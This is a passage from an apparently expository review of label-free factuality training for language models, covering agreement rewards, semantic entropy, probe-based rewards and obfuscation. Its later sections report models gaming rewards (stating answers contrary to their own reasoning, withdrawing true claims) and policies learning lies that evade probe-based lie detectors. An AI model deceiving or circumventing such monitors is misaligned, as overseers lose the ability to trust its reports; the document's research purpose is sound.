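| Llama-2 | None | 12.2 / 5.2 (70%) | 11.8 / 6.8 (64%) |
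| Llama-2 | Confidence | 11.3 / 2.1 (85%) | 11.4 / 4.8 (70%) |
| Llama-2 | Wikipedia | 17.1 / 2.0 (90%) | 12.5 / 3.5 (78%) |

Training on confidence-based preferences produced most of the accuracy gain that training on Wikipedia-based preferences did for biographies, but less than half for medical answers. It also led both models to state fewer correct facts in their biographies than before. The comparison somewhat favours Wikipedia, because Tian and colleagues evaluated the models with the same fact-checking procedure that had produced the Wikipedia preferences.

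The confidence result is hard to interpret as evidence about honesty for two reasons. The 20 answers always came from Llama-1, even when the model in training was Llama-2, so Llama-2 learned from another model's confidence. The score also doesn't depend on whether the claim matches the largest group of answers. If a biography claims that Yo-Yo Ma plays the flute and 19 of the 20 answers are "cello", the false claim still scores 0.95. The method therefore favours texts about things the model knows, even when they contradict what it believes.

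### Asking the model to judge its own claims

*Self-Alignment for Factuality* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) avoids that second problem by asking the model about the claim itself. The model sees a question and a proposed answer and chooses between "True" and "False". The probability it gives to "True" is the claim's score. As before, DPO trains the model to prefer texts whose claims have a higher average score.

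The model's judgements were overconfident, so the researchers trained them on about 82,000 questions from Wikipedia and a collection of multiple-choice tasks. They sampled answers to these questions and labelled each one by comparing it with a reference answer. The method therefore uses reference answers from outside the model, though not for the tasks on which they tested it.

The results below are for Llama-2-7B. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that tempt models to repeat common human falsehoods:

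| Source of preferences | Biography claims right | TruthfulQA, written answers true | TruthfulQA, multiple choice right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.5% | 50.4% | 28.9% |
| Tian and colleagues' confidence score | 42.7% | not tested | not tested |
| Largest group of answers with one meaning | not tested | 44.4% | 42.5% |
| Self-judgement, untrained | 42.7% | 44.5% | 43.2% |
| Self-judgement, trained on labelled answers | 46.5% | 55.1% | 44.1% |

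Training without labelled answers made the written answers true less often, although they became more informative and the multiple-choice scores rose. A model that has absorbed a popular misconception will repeat it consistently, so agreement would be expected to mislead in this case. The evidence is mixed, however, because all three TruthfulQA methods made the older LLaMA-7B's written answers more truthful. Zhang, Peng and colleagues suggest that Tian and colleagues' method did poorly here because it had few training prompts.

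### Learning when to abstain

Tjandra and colleagues used semantic entropy to decide which questions a model should decline to answer. For each of 2,000 training questions, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave one standard answer at low temperature and ten more at high temperature. If the semantic entropy of the ten was above a threshold, the training target became "I don't know the answer." Otherwise, the target was the standard answer. They then trained the model on these targets with supervised fine-tuning.

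In the bridge example, the entropy is 0.90, so a threshold of 0.75 leads to abstention but a threshold of 1 does not. Ten identical wrong answers have zero entropy, which is below every threshold, so the model trains on the error.

Accuracy on the answered questions is a poor test of this method, since a model could answer only ten questions and look excellent. The researchers therefore introduced the accuracy-engagement distance. With $C$ right answers, $I$ wrong answers and $D$ questions in total, it is

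$$\text{AED}=\sqrt{\frac{I^2+(D-C)^2}{2D^2}}$$

Zero is perfect. A model that answers everything and gets 70% right scores 0.30, and one that never answers scores 0.71. The table gives averages over several datasets for questions like those in training:

| Method | Sentence-length answers | Short answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.380 | 0.467 |
| Abstain where the model was wrong (needs labels) | 0.399 | 0.469 |
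| Abstain where the exact wording varied | 0.521 | 0.438 |
| Semantic entropy, small grouping model | 0.411 | 0.427 |
| Semantic entropy, Llama-3-70B as grouping model | 0.364 | 0.428 |

The 30.1% improvement that Tjandra and colleagues report is relative to the method based on exact wording, which does badly with full sentences because the model can phrase the same answer in many ways. Compared with the original model, the improvement is about 4% for sentences and 8% for short answers. The improvement for sentences also depended on a grouping model almost nine times the size of the model being trained. The method also needs some labels, because the researchers trained a model at each of nine thresholds and chose the one with the best distance on validation questions, which they could compute only by grading answers.

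### Agreement beside a correctness reward

Some 2026 work on factual errors uses agreement alongside a correctness reward, as in Liu, Caciularu and colleagues' method for putting uncertainty into words. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) gives each sampled answer a correctness reward and a separate calibration reward that relies on grouping the samples by meaning.

Zhuang, Pan and colleagues (2026) use semantic entropy in *DEEPO* to decide when to give a model a hint. They train models to answer questions about images and video, using GRPO with a correctness reward. GRPO provides no learning signal when every answer in a group is wrong, so when entropy is high, the training program gives the model the opening of a worked solution, cut off before the answer. Among hinted questions that the model had first answered wrong every time, it then answered 60% correctly at least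 once.

In their measurements, agreement was also a useful but imperfect sign of correctness. The share of groups with no right answer was 63% in the tenth of questions with the highest entropy and 12% in the tenth with the lowest, where answers agreed most. As Zhuang and colleagues point out, their trigger misses cases where a model is consistently and confidently wrong.

### Why a reward for agreement entrenches errors

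*Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) turns semantic entropy into the training objective itself. Its method, EMPO, pays each answer the share of samples that have the same meaning. An answer from group $k$ earns $p_k$, and the policy gives such an answer with probability $p_k$, so the average reward is

$$\sum_k p_k^2$$

For the bridge question this is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46. It reaches its maximum of 1 when all the answers are the same. The formula does not use the date the bridge actually opened.

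A more common version is the majority-vote reward, which pays 1 for matching the most frequent answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose that the bridge actually opened in 1934, the answer with three samples. GRPO then assigns these advantages:

| Answer | Samples | Group-share reward | Majority-vote reward | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1932 (wrong) | 6 | 0.78 | 0.82 | −0.65 |
| 1934 (right) | 3 | −0.89 | −1.22 | 1.53 |
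| 1928 (wrong) | 1 | −2.00 | −1.22 | −0.65 |

Both agreement rewards reinforce the common wrong answer, 1932, and suppress the right one. The next group will probably contain more answers of 1932, which makes it even more likely to remain the majority answer.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, calculate how quickly this can happen with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. If each round of training reached the best policy and the next round started from it, the odds of the majority answer would grow by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ per round. With $\beta=1$, a 60% majority would become 80%, then 92%, then 97%. Real updates move only part of the way, but the researchers prove that the policy still converges to the starting model's majority answer if the majority never changes and every update strengthens it. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025)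 contains a similar proof.

Sometimes the majority does change, if two answers start out close together. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, analyse this case as a race. When each answer has its own adjustable score, the chance that the runner-up wins is approximately

$$\Pr\left(Y>\frac{\text{initial gap}}{\sigma\sqrt{\eta}}\right)$$

where $Y$ is a standard normal variable, the gap is the difference between the two leaders' scores, $\sigma$ measures the noise in the votes and $\eta$ is the size of the training steps. In a simulated question with two close leaders, the runner-up won 30% of the time. In a real network the answers share parameters, so pushing down an unpopular answer can also drag down one of the leaders, and this shifts the odds.

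Hwang and colleagues then trained three models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They counted a question as decided once an answer reached 95% probability. In the runs they continued for 300 steps, no other answer overtook the winner on any of the 1,792 decided questions. A few early samples can thus turn a near tie into near certainty, even though the model has learned nothing new about the question.

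This kind of sharpening doesn't necessarily lower accuracy. If the most common answer is right on most questions, a model that always gives it does better than one that sometimes gives a different answer. But the training removes the disagreement that used to warn of a possible error. Four samples in ten disagreed with the wrong date before training and none do afterwards, so both self-consistency and semantic entropy indicate full confidence in it.

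### Why accuracy rises at first

Some wrong majority answers become right during training because the model's answers to all questions depend on the same parameters, so training on one question also changes the answers to others. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) measured this effect in mathematics training in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. With batches of 64 or more questions, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. The first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base contained 76 questions with a wrong majority, and the update made right answers more likely on 82% of them.

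The explanation is that unrelated errors push the parameters in different directions and cancel out, while right votes tend to push in a shared direction. To test this, the researchers corrupted correct labels and compared the resulting update with the one from the original labels, using a measure that is 1 for the same direction and 0 for an unrelated one. Flipping 20% of the labels at random left the measure at about 1, while flipping the same share by a rule based on response length lowered it to 0.29. Majority votes behaved like the random flips on all five models examined.

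Wilson and colleagues expect the method to fail where many questions share an error, as with widespread misconceptions. They didn't test such questions, but the drop in Llama-2's truthful answers on TruthfulQA fits their prediction.

After 20 steps, training on majority votes had raised single-answer accuracy on a mathematics test by 24 points, compared with 26 for training on correct labels. But the accuracy of a majority vote over 64 samples rose only from 74.7% to 77.2%, compared with 84.5% under correct labels. Most of the benefit was that a single answer became about as accurate as a vote had been before training, as one would expect from sharpening.

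### Why it later falls

Accuracy often collapses in longer runs. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by rewarding answers that matched the most common of 32 answers to each problem. When the model trained on DAPO, a set of about 17,000 competition problems, its accuracy on separate tests rose as fast as with correct labels and roughly doubled. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, then collapsed just as the reward jumped toward its maximum. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem.

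The model collapses into giving the same answer to every question, which goes beyond entrenching the majority answer to each one. This also earns the full reward, and it may be easier to learn than mathematics. The collapse therefore depends on parameters shared across questions, as the early gains do.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision? (2026)* reports that after 846 training steps, Qwen2.5-3B gave 0 as its final answer to a science question about dissolving sugar, although its written reasoning had correctly arrived at 68.4 grams. It did the same on a problem about a rotating wheel. Both answers earned the full reward because the final answer in every other sample was also 0. If the reasoning reflects what the model takes to be true, these errors are not sincere, and the reward has trained the model to state something else.

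He, Zuo and colleagues tested whether better settings would prevent the decline. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with five rewards that needed no labels and tuned each one separately. The decline was slowest with majority voting and "self-certainty", which rewards peaked probabilities for each next token. Rewarding the probability of the whole output led to very short answers, because every extra token lowers that probability. Rewards for low token entropy led to repetition, since repeated text is easy to predict. Even with the most stable settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

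Training stability depended heavily on the starting model. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200, while a version of the Qwen model already trained on worked reasoning remained stable throughout. Much of the positive evidence for agreement rewards comes from Qwen models on mathematics, and Wilson and colleagues note that Qwen models can improve even under rewards unrelated to correctness, so the early gains may be smaller with other models or tasks.

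### Stopping early and fixing the labels

The simplest remedy is to stop training before the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of the DAPO dataset, about 170 problems with known answers, and stopped when accuracy on them peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets peaked at almost the same step, so a small set of known answers was enough to decide when to stop. Stopping early prevents the collapse, but it doesn't undo the errors that training has already reinforced.

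They also tried taking majority answers from the starting model once and using them as fixed labels. The model could then no longer raise its reward by making its samples agree on something new. For example, answering 0 to every question would match almost none of the labels. Training became stable and reached about the same accuracy as with constantly updated votes. Wilson and colleagues, however, found that labels from the starting model were almost as accurate as fresh ones but produced much less of the update that correct labels would have given. The two findings are compatible, since one concerns accuracy over long runs and the other the quality of individual updates. Together they suggest that fixed labels make training somewhat slower but more stable.

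### Choosing easier or fewer questions

Another approach is to train only on questions where the vote is likely to be right. Shafayat and colleagues kept the third of the DAPO dataset on which the starting model's answers agreed most, which requires no labels. Accuracy kept improving over three passes through the data and came close to the accuracy from training on the whole dataset with correct labels.

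Small datasets also prevent collapse. In experiments by He, Zuo and colleagues, training on 32 or 128 problems remained stable for 600 steps, while training on 512 or more always ended in collapse. They suggest that a model can memorize its answers to a few problems without changing much else. In one run with 32 problems, the model's most common initial answer was wrong for almost every problem. The model became certain of those wrong answers, yet its accuracy on other mathematics tests improved.

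This matters for test-time training, in which a model trains on the unlabelled questions it is about to answer. *From the Inside Out* (2026) describes such a run with Qwen2.5-7B on problems from the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. The share of answers matching the majority quickly reached its maximum, and accuracy levelled off at around step 125 but did not collapse.

### Adding a second opinion

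*Co-rewarding* (2025) makes agreement harder to fake by also comparing a model's answers with its majority answer to a rephrased version of the question. Voting accuracy stayed stable with this method, whereas it fell sharply with ordinary majority voting. Rephrasing can expose answers that depend on a question's exact wording, but not errors the model makes however the question is worded.

*CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) addresses a related problem in preference training. When a model repeatedly ranks its own responses and learns from the rankings, small biases in the rankings can build up. The method compares the current model's ranking with the previous version's and gives less weight to preferences when the two disagree. Here too, the method cannot detect a bias that both versions share.

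A model can also check answers instead of counting votes. He, Zuo and colleagues tried this on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Solutions are hard to find but can be checked with simple arithmetic. Qwen3-1.7B improved from just over 60% to more than 80% with its own verdicts as the reward. The corresponding base model's verdicts became less reliable around step 200, as the policy learned to exploit them, and then recovered.

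Facts don't offer the same advantage, since checking a date from memory requires the same knowledge as recalling it. Zhang, Peng and colleagues compared Llama-2's accuracy when it chose an option directly with its accuracy when it judged each option true or false. Before any training on labelled answers, judging each option raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 54% to 65% but lowered it slightly on medical exam questions, from 30.7% to 29.7%.

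Mixing some verified answers into training would address the problem more directly, because the model would then sometimes lose reward for a confident error. Shafayat and colleagues leave this to future work. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* takes a similar approach, but it applies its correctness reward to every sampled answer, so it needs as many labels as RLVR does.

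## Probes on internal activations as a reward

Unlike agreement rewards, a reward based on a probe might catch a mistake that a model makes consistently, because the activations behind an answer may contain information about its reliability that the answer itself doesn't show.

### Fitting a probe

Researchers start with texts labelled for the property they care about, such as true and false statements. They run each text through the model and record the activations at a chosen layer, either at one token (a word or piece of a word) or averaged over several. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, used a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, which gives a list $h$ of 8,192 numbers for each text. They chose logistic regression as the probe:

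$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Here $w$ is a list of weights, one for each activation, and $b$ is a constant. The sum $w\cdot h+b$ is the logit. A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5 and a logit of 2 gives 0.88. Fitting adjusts $w$ and $b$ to get the best average log score on the labelled texts, while the model's own parameters stay fixed.

A probe that does well on new examples from the same dataset may still have learned the wrong thing. If most of the false statements contain dates, a probe that detects dates will seem to detect falsehood. *Not One Belief* (2026) warns that a probe can learn the task from its labels without revealing what the activations represent. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025), probes for false answers did little better than chance outside their training data, even on similar kinds of questions.

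### Falsehood, lying and uncertainty

What a probe detects depends on how researchers label its training texts. They might want to know whether a claim is false, whether the model is lying, or how uncertain the model is. The referee's sincere error and Ibbieta's accidental truth show how the three targets come apart:

| Target | Source of the labels | Should it flag a sincere error? | Should it flag an accidental truth? |
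|---|---|---|---|
| Falsehood | The facts | Yes | No |
| Lying | What the model answers when nothing pushes it to lie | No | Yes |
| Uncertainty | How much the model's own answers vary | Only if the model was unsure | Only if the model was unsure |

Labels for lying are the hardest to get right. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) describes a probe fitted to 306 pairs of instructions to the model, one to be honest and one to deceive. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) instead defines a lie as an answer that contradicts what the model says consistently in its usual role as an assistant. It keeps only questions that the assistant answers correctly, and *Did you lie?* (2026) uses a similar filter. Filtering this way ensures that the model knows the answer it contradicts, but it also makes every lie in the data false, so the labels alone can't distinguish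 a probe for lying from a probe for falsehood.

Ying and colleagues fitted probes to five kinds of truth (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics), and a probe fitted to one kind usually worked on the others. They then tested the probes on sycophantic lies. To collect these, they asked the model science and mathematics questions, asked again with a note saying that a supposed expert preferred a particular answer, and kept the cases where the model switched to that answer. The probes detected these lies barely better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55. A probe fitted to all the datasets together did well on all of them, so the activations contain a general signal, but finding it required examples of each kind of lie.

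Even a good probe for lying would miss sincere errors. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) compares two models with equally hostile behaviour, one that conceals its aims and one that rationalizes them. In the middle layers, the probe flagged the first model 96% of the time and the second 21%, less often than it flagged an honest model (33%). This is the right result for a measure of honesty, but a reward based on this probe would not correct the second model.

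### Labels from the model's own samples

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained probes to predict a model's uncertainty without external labels of correctness. For each question, the model gave one standard answer, and the researchers recorded the activations near the end of that answer. They then sampled ten more answers at a higher temperature and computed the semantic entropy of those samples. They split the questions into high and low entropy at the threshold that minimized variation within the groups, and fitted a logistic regression to predict the group from the activations. The fitted probe could then estimate the uncertainty of a new answer without extra samples.

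The probes predicted high entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. They did almost as well with activations recorded before the model began its answer. In one test, the researchers gave Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answer to each trivia question. Its accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, although it had never seen questions with passages. Some of the highest AUROC scores are less impressive because one biomedical dataset has many yes-or-no questions. These naturally produce low entropy, so a probe could do well by recognizing the type of question.

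Kossen and colleagues also fitted probes to correctness labels. On familiar tasks, these probes and the semantic entropy probes detected wrong answers about equally well. On unfamiliar tasks, the semantic entropy probes had an AUROC 2 to 10 points higher, depending on the model. The researchers suggest that uncertainty is easier to read from activations because it is a property of the model, while correctness also depends on the outside world.

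Researchers built these probes to detect errors, not to train models. As a reward, a semantic entropy probe would take much less compute than sampling ten answers each time, but it would also miss errors the model makes consistently.

### From a reading to a reward

In reinforcement learning, a training program can run each output through a frozen copy of the starting model, apply the probe to that copy's activations and convert the result into a reward. The policy can then change its reward only by changing its text, because the reward is not computed from the policy's own activations.

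In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) used this design to train a model that writes exercises for other models. Their probe predicted whether an exercise would be hard but solvable, and training raised the share of suitable programming exercises from 10.1% to 20.0%. They rewarded the logit instead of the probability because it preserves differences between high-scoring outputs. Logits of 4 and 6, for example, become nearly equal probabilities of 0.982 and 0.998. They also found that an accurate and well-calibrated probe can still be a poor reward if it gives nearly the same score to everything the policy currently writes, which leaves the policy almost nothing to learn from. They therefore measured how much the reward varied across the policy's outputs before training.

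*Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) applies a related idea to factual errors, with a reward based on the model's attention patterns. Goodfire, an interpretability company, ran the most detailed test of probe rewards for factual text.

### Flagging claims and grading the response

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google with 12 billion parameters, to deal with false claims in its own long answers. They call the method reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR), where a feature is a concept that the model represents in its activations. Each round of training has five steps:

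1. The policy writes long answers to factual questions.
2. A frozen copy of the starting model reads them. One probe locates the words that make each checkable claim, and a second estimates the probability that the claim is false.
3. The training program picks claims with a probability of at least 0.7. For each one, the policy writes 32 short responses, each of which maintains, retracts or corrects the claim.
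4. The frozen copy reads the responses. One probe estimates whether a correction succeeded, and another does the same for retractions.
5. The program compares the 32 rewards and reinforces the better responses, much as GRPO does.

In one of the paper's examples, a biography of Grace Kelly mentions a family estate called "Kylemore Manor". The response denies that she staged plays at any such estate and adds where she trained as an actress. A retraction would have withdrawn the claim about the estate without replacing it.

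The probe's reading isn't the whole reward. The frozen copy also answers written questions about each response, such as whether it is readable and specific. The program then applies these rules:

| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Unreadable or badly formatted | −0.2 |
| Maintains the claim | 0 |
| Too vague, or doesn't do what it announces | 0 |
| Retracts the claim | The probe's probability of success minus $\lambda$, limited to 0.1–0.95, then multiplied by 0.65 |
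| Corrects the claim | The probe's probability of success, limited to 0.1–0.95 (or to 0.65 if the correction isn't specific enough) |

Retractions are easier than corrections, so without an adjustment the policy would mostly retract. The program raises $\lambda$ when retractions exceed 40% of the usable responses and lowers it when they fall below 40%.

### Where the probes' labels came from

The four probes were trained on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger Google model. Gemma wrote about 77,000 answers to questions on subjects such as medicine, law and history. Gemini extracted roughly 5 million claims from these answers and checked each claim twice with web search. A claim kept its label if the two checks agreed. Of the claims, 65% were supported, 23% were not and 12% remained undecided.

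Gemma then responded to each unsupported claim, and Gemini, again using web search, graded the corrections and retractions. Only 15% of Gemma's corrections fixed the error without adding a new one, while 69% of its retractions withdrew the right claim. These grades were the training labels for the two probes that later supplied the reward.

The reward therefore approximates an external check with little compute, since the probes predict what Gemini would have decided. Prasad and colleagues argue that this works because Gemma already represents whether a claim is factual, so a small probe only needs to learn to read that information. Goodfire's web article on the method, *Features as Rewards*, suggests several reasons Gemma might not use this information when it writes. The model may not treat the task as factual recall, since it also learned to write fiction, or earlier training may have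 rewarded fluent and confident inventions. Gemma's internal check may also happen in a part of the network that has little influence on the output.

The first 300 training steps needed about 9.8 million grades. Gemini's web searches alone would have cost $344,064, or 3.5 cents per grade, while the probe-based reward cost $3,818 in computing time, about 90 times less. This comparison leaves out the cost of labelling the probes' training data. If each labelling request used one search at the same price, the labels would have cost roughly $60,000. Including them makes the probe-based reward about five times cheaper than the searches for a single training run, though later runs could reuse the probes.

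### Calibration, and judging in words

Prasad and colleagues plotted the probes' probabilities against Gemini's labels and report that the probes were well calibrated. The probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.94 on new examples, and the other three had AUROCs of 0.88.

These figures are for neatly separated claims. When the probes also had to locate the claims in the trained policy's text, 85% of the claims they flagged were false, but they flagged only 56% of all the false claims.

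A cheaper alternative would be to ask Gemma to grade its own responses in words. To compare the two, the researchers had the untrained model write up to 256 responses to each flagged claim and choose the best one, using either the probes or Gemma's own ratings from 1 to 10. The table gives the share of flagged false claims that the chosen response resolved, whether by correction or by retraction:

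| Selection method | Resolved |
|---|---|
| A single response, no selection | 17% |
| Best of 256 by Gemma's written ratings | 22% |
| Best of 256 by the probes | 34% |

The probes extracted more useful information than Gemma's ratings did. In an earlier version of the project, training on written ratings made the policy state more falsehoods. Other research also suggests that activations and stated confidence carry different information. *Not One Belief* cites a finding that the direction in activation space that predicts a model's accuracy is almost at right angles to the one behind its stated confidence.

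This comparison doesn't establish whether the probes detect what Gemma believes. The probes were trained on hundreds of thousands of graded responses, while Gemma rated its responses without such training. A fairer comparison would train Gemma to give written ratings using the same labels, as Zhang, Peng and colleagues did with Llama's true-or-false judgements. The probes may have learned which kinds of claims Gemini tends to reject, such as very specific citations, in addition to anything Gemma represents about an individual claim.

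### Where the 58% comes from

Prasad and colleagues report 58% fewer hallucinations on 999 new questions for the full system, in which the probes keep scanning the text as the policy writes it. The policy writes 32 responses to each flagged claim. The system selects the most common action among them, uses the probes to choose the best response of that type, and inserts it directly after the claim.

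These averages over three training runs show what each part contributes. A false claim here is one that Gemini found to be unsupported:

| Setup | False claims per answer | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model alone | 17.5 | – |
| Trained policy alone | 15.8 | 10% |
| Trained policy with responses placed in its text | 9.6 | 45% |
| The same, after subtracting resolved claims | 7.4 | 58% |

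The trained policy accounts for 10 points of the reduction, the placement of responses in the text for 35, and the resolved claims for 13. Without the probes, the trained model would give only the 10% reduction, and about a quarter of its claims would still be false. The trained policy made 63.4 claims per answer and the starting model made 63.6, so this smaller gain doesn't come from writing less.

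The 35 points arise because the policy continues from text that already contains a correction, so it doesn't build on the original error and may become more careful in general. It also makes about 7% fewer claims, which is far too small a change to explain the whole effect. Much of the benefit needs no training. Goodfire reports that placing the untrained model's responses in its text in the same way reduced false claims by 24.9%. With resolved claims included, the untrained model and the probes achieved a total reduction of about 31%, which training raised to 58%.

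Supervised fine-tuning helped less. When the researchers trained Gemma on the responses used to fit the probes, the full system reached 39.4%, and the model alone produced as many false claims as before. This was a single run, but it suggests that reinforcement learning made better use of the labels than supervised fine-tuning did.

A "resolved" claim may have been retracted rather than corrected. Among the false claims that the probes caught, the policy corrected 22%, properly retracted 36% and mishandled the remaining 42%. A retracted claim stays in the answer, followed by a sentence that withdraws it without giving the correct fact.

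### True claims that the policy withdraws

The reward rules have a less obvious consequence. Maintaining a claim earns nothing, while a clear retraction earns at least 0.065, even if the probe considers it hopeless. The policy therefore has no reason to stand by a flagged claim, although some flagged claims are true. The table shows how its single responses changed during training:

| Training step | False claims fixed | False claims properly retracted | True claims maintained |
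|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 13% | 37% |
| 60 | 3% | 50% | 5% |
| 96 | 10% | 21% | 0.3% |
| 360 | 17% | 36% | 0% |

At first the policy learned mainly to retract. As $\lambda$ grew, it made retractions less attractive, and the policy learned to fix more errors. By the end, the policy withdrew or "corrected" every true claim that the probes had flagged. This happened about 0.9 times per answer in the full system, and the 58% figure already counts each case as a new error.

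If the flag is right 85% of the time, it makes sense for the policy to withdraw every flagged claim, but its response then reflects the flag and not its own view of the claim. This matters for honesty because many retractions also describe the model itself, such as "I'm not familiar with" a case or paper. The reward depends on whether Gemini would accept the retraction, not on whether the model lacks the knowledge. In one answer about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the policy corrected a detail of the case and later said it knew of no such case. It then kept discussing the case and retracting what it had written. Prasad and colleagues found similar breakdowns in about 3% of answers, and expect a more capable model and training on text with inserted responses to solve the problem.

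### Side effects and the choice of grader

Scores on ten standard benchmarks changed little. The largest drop was two points on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 69.2% to 67.2%, and most others moved by less than one point. The mathematics results are weak evidence, because the starting model scored only 23.3% on the MATH benchmark, compared with the 83.8% that Google had published. The researchers suggest that differences in prompting and scoring may explain the gap. A test that understates the model's ability this much could fail to detect some damage.

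Gemini also compared 999 pairs of answers for accuracy, completeness, clarity and specificity, and chose the trained policy's answer 50.9% of the time. The policy generated these answers without inserted responses, so the comparison doesn't cover the interruptions that readers would see in the full system's output.

Gemini both labelled the training data and graded the final results. If it consistently rejects a certain kind of true claim, the probes can learn that mistake, the policy can learn to avoid such claims, and the evaluation will count the change as an improvement. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 examples by hand, repeating the web searches. This should catch common labelling errors but could easily miss rare ones.

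## What training does to the internal signal

Suppose a probe flags 20% of a model's answers as dishonest before training and 2% afterwards. The model may have become more honest, or it may be as dishonest as before in a form that the probe misses. The second outcome is obfuscation, in which training changes the model so that an internal signal no longer detects the behaviour it was built to detect. The model need not intend to hide anything, because training reinforces whatever lowers the probe's score. For that reason, Fel, Kowal and colleagues prefer the word "circumvention" in the Goodfire study *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026).

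Obfuscation can do more damage than a failed training run, because developers also want to use probes to audit finished models. Neel Nanda (2026), in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training*, says the strongest objection to probe rewards is that people hope to keep interpretability as a test set. On this view, training against a probe may fail to fix the behaviour and may also ruin the audit. Nanda still supports the research, because all training optimizes some imperfect proxy and he doesn't yet trust any lie detector enough to treat its use in audits as settled.

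### Three ways to use the score

How much training can distort a probe depends on how the score enters the update. Let $s(y)$ be the probe's score for an output $y$, and $\pi_\theta(y)$ the probability that a policy with parameters $\theta$ writes it. The average score can change in two ways:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[s]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[s(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\bigr]+\mathbb{E}\bigl[\nabla_\theta s(y)\bigr]$$

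The first term changes how often the policy writes each text, and the second changes the score that the same text receives.

| Design | Terms in the update | Activations that the probe reads |
|---|---|---|
| The probe reads a frozen copy | First only | Always the same for the same text |
| The probe reads the current model, with no gradient through its score | First only | Drift as the model learns |
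| The probe reads the current model, with a gradient through its score | Both | The update changes them directly |

When the probe reads a frozen copy of the model, as in Prasad and colleagues' training on false claims, its score can fall only if the text changes. The new text may be more honest, or the probe may misjudge it. Using a frozen copy also doesn't show whether the probe would still work on the trained policy's own activations, which matters to anyone who wants to monitor that policy later.

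### Paying more for a lie than for the truth

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested a deliberately bad incentive. They built a set of about 65,000 questions, each with background information, a truthful response and a deceptive one. In one example, the chief financial officer of an entertainment company asks the company's AI app whether anything unusual has happened. The app's log records that it recommended unsuitable content to children. The app admits this in the truthful response and reports no incidents in the deceptive one. A response counts as deceptive only if it contradicts information in the conversation, so the model has the correct information and few deceptive responses are sincere errors.

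Cundy and Gleave fitted a linear probe to 5% of the data and used it as a lie detector to label the rest. An undetected lie earned 2, the truth earned 1 and a detected lie earned −1. These values represent the preferences of cheap human raters who favor the deceptive response unless the detector flags it, in which case an expert checks it. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the resulting preferences, using either DPO or GRPO. For GRPO, they first trained a separate reward model to predict the preferences. The detector used only the original model's activations and finished labeling before the policy's training began, so the setup is close to the frozen-copy design.

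If the detector catches a share $t$ of all lies, a policy that lies without regard to the detector earns on average

$$2(1-t)-t=2-3t$$

This is less than the 1 point for the truth whenever $t$ is above one third. A fairly weak detector would therefore be enough if the policy couldn't learn which lies go undetected. The table shows three of the trained models, each tested on 100 prompts:

| Training method | Lies the detector caught during labelling | Deceptive responses after training |
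|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

At a detection rate of 57%, indiscriminate lying would earn only 0.29, so the first policy must have learned to favour lies that the detector missed. Across all the GRPO runs, deception exceeded 85% when the detection rate was below roughly 70 to 75%. With DPO, deception rose gradually as the detector got weaker but stayed under 25% at realistic detection rates. The original model already deceived on about 22% of the prompts, so DPO mostly prevented an increase.

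Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to exploration, which DPO's fixed pairs largely rule out. DPO's limited ability to optimize a reward is normally a disadvantage, but it protects the model when the reward is wrong.

The strength of the KL penalty also affected how often the model lied. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a weak penalty led to undetected lies in about 90% of responses, and strengthening it reduced deception toward zero. With a detector that caught about 90%, the penalty's strength made much less difference. The penalty favoured honesty here because the reference model seldom lied, so it would not give the same protection with a dishonest reference model.

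A more capable reward model generally led to more deception at the same detection rate, which could become a problem as models improve, although experiments with models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no clear trend with size. The researchers also tried penalizing every response the detector flagged, without an expert's review, so honest responses were sometimes penalized as lies. Preliminary results resembled the main ones at detection rates of 50 to 90%, but deception rose again at higher rates, where false alarms became common. Rewards that use a probe's reading directly also have no expert to correct such mistakes.

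### When honesty earns just as much

Cundy and Gleave's percentages depend on the extra point for a successful lie. Suppose the truth earns 1, a detected lie −1 and an undetected lie $1+m$. Indiscriminate lying then pays only if

$$t<\frac{m}{2+m}$$

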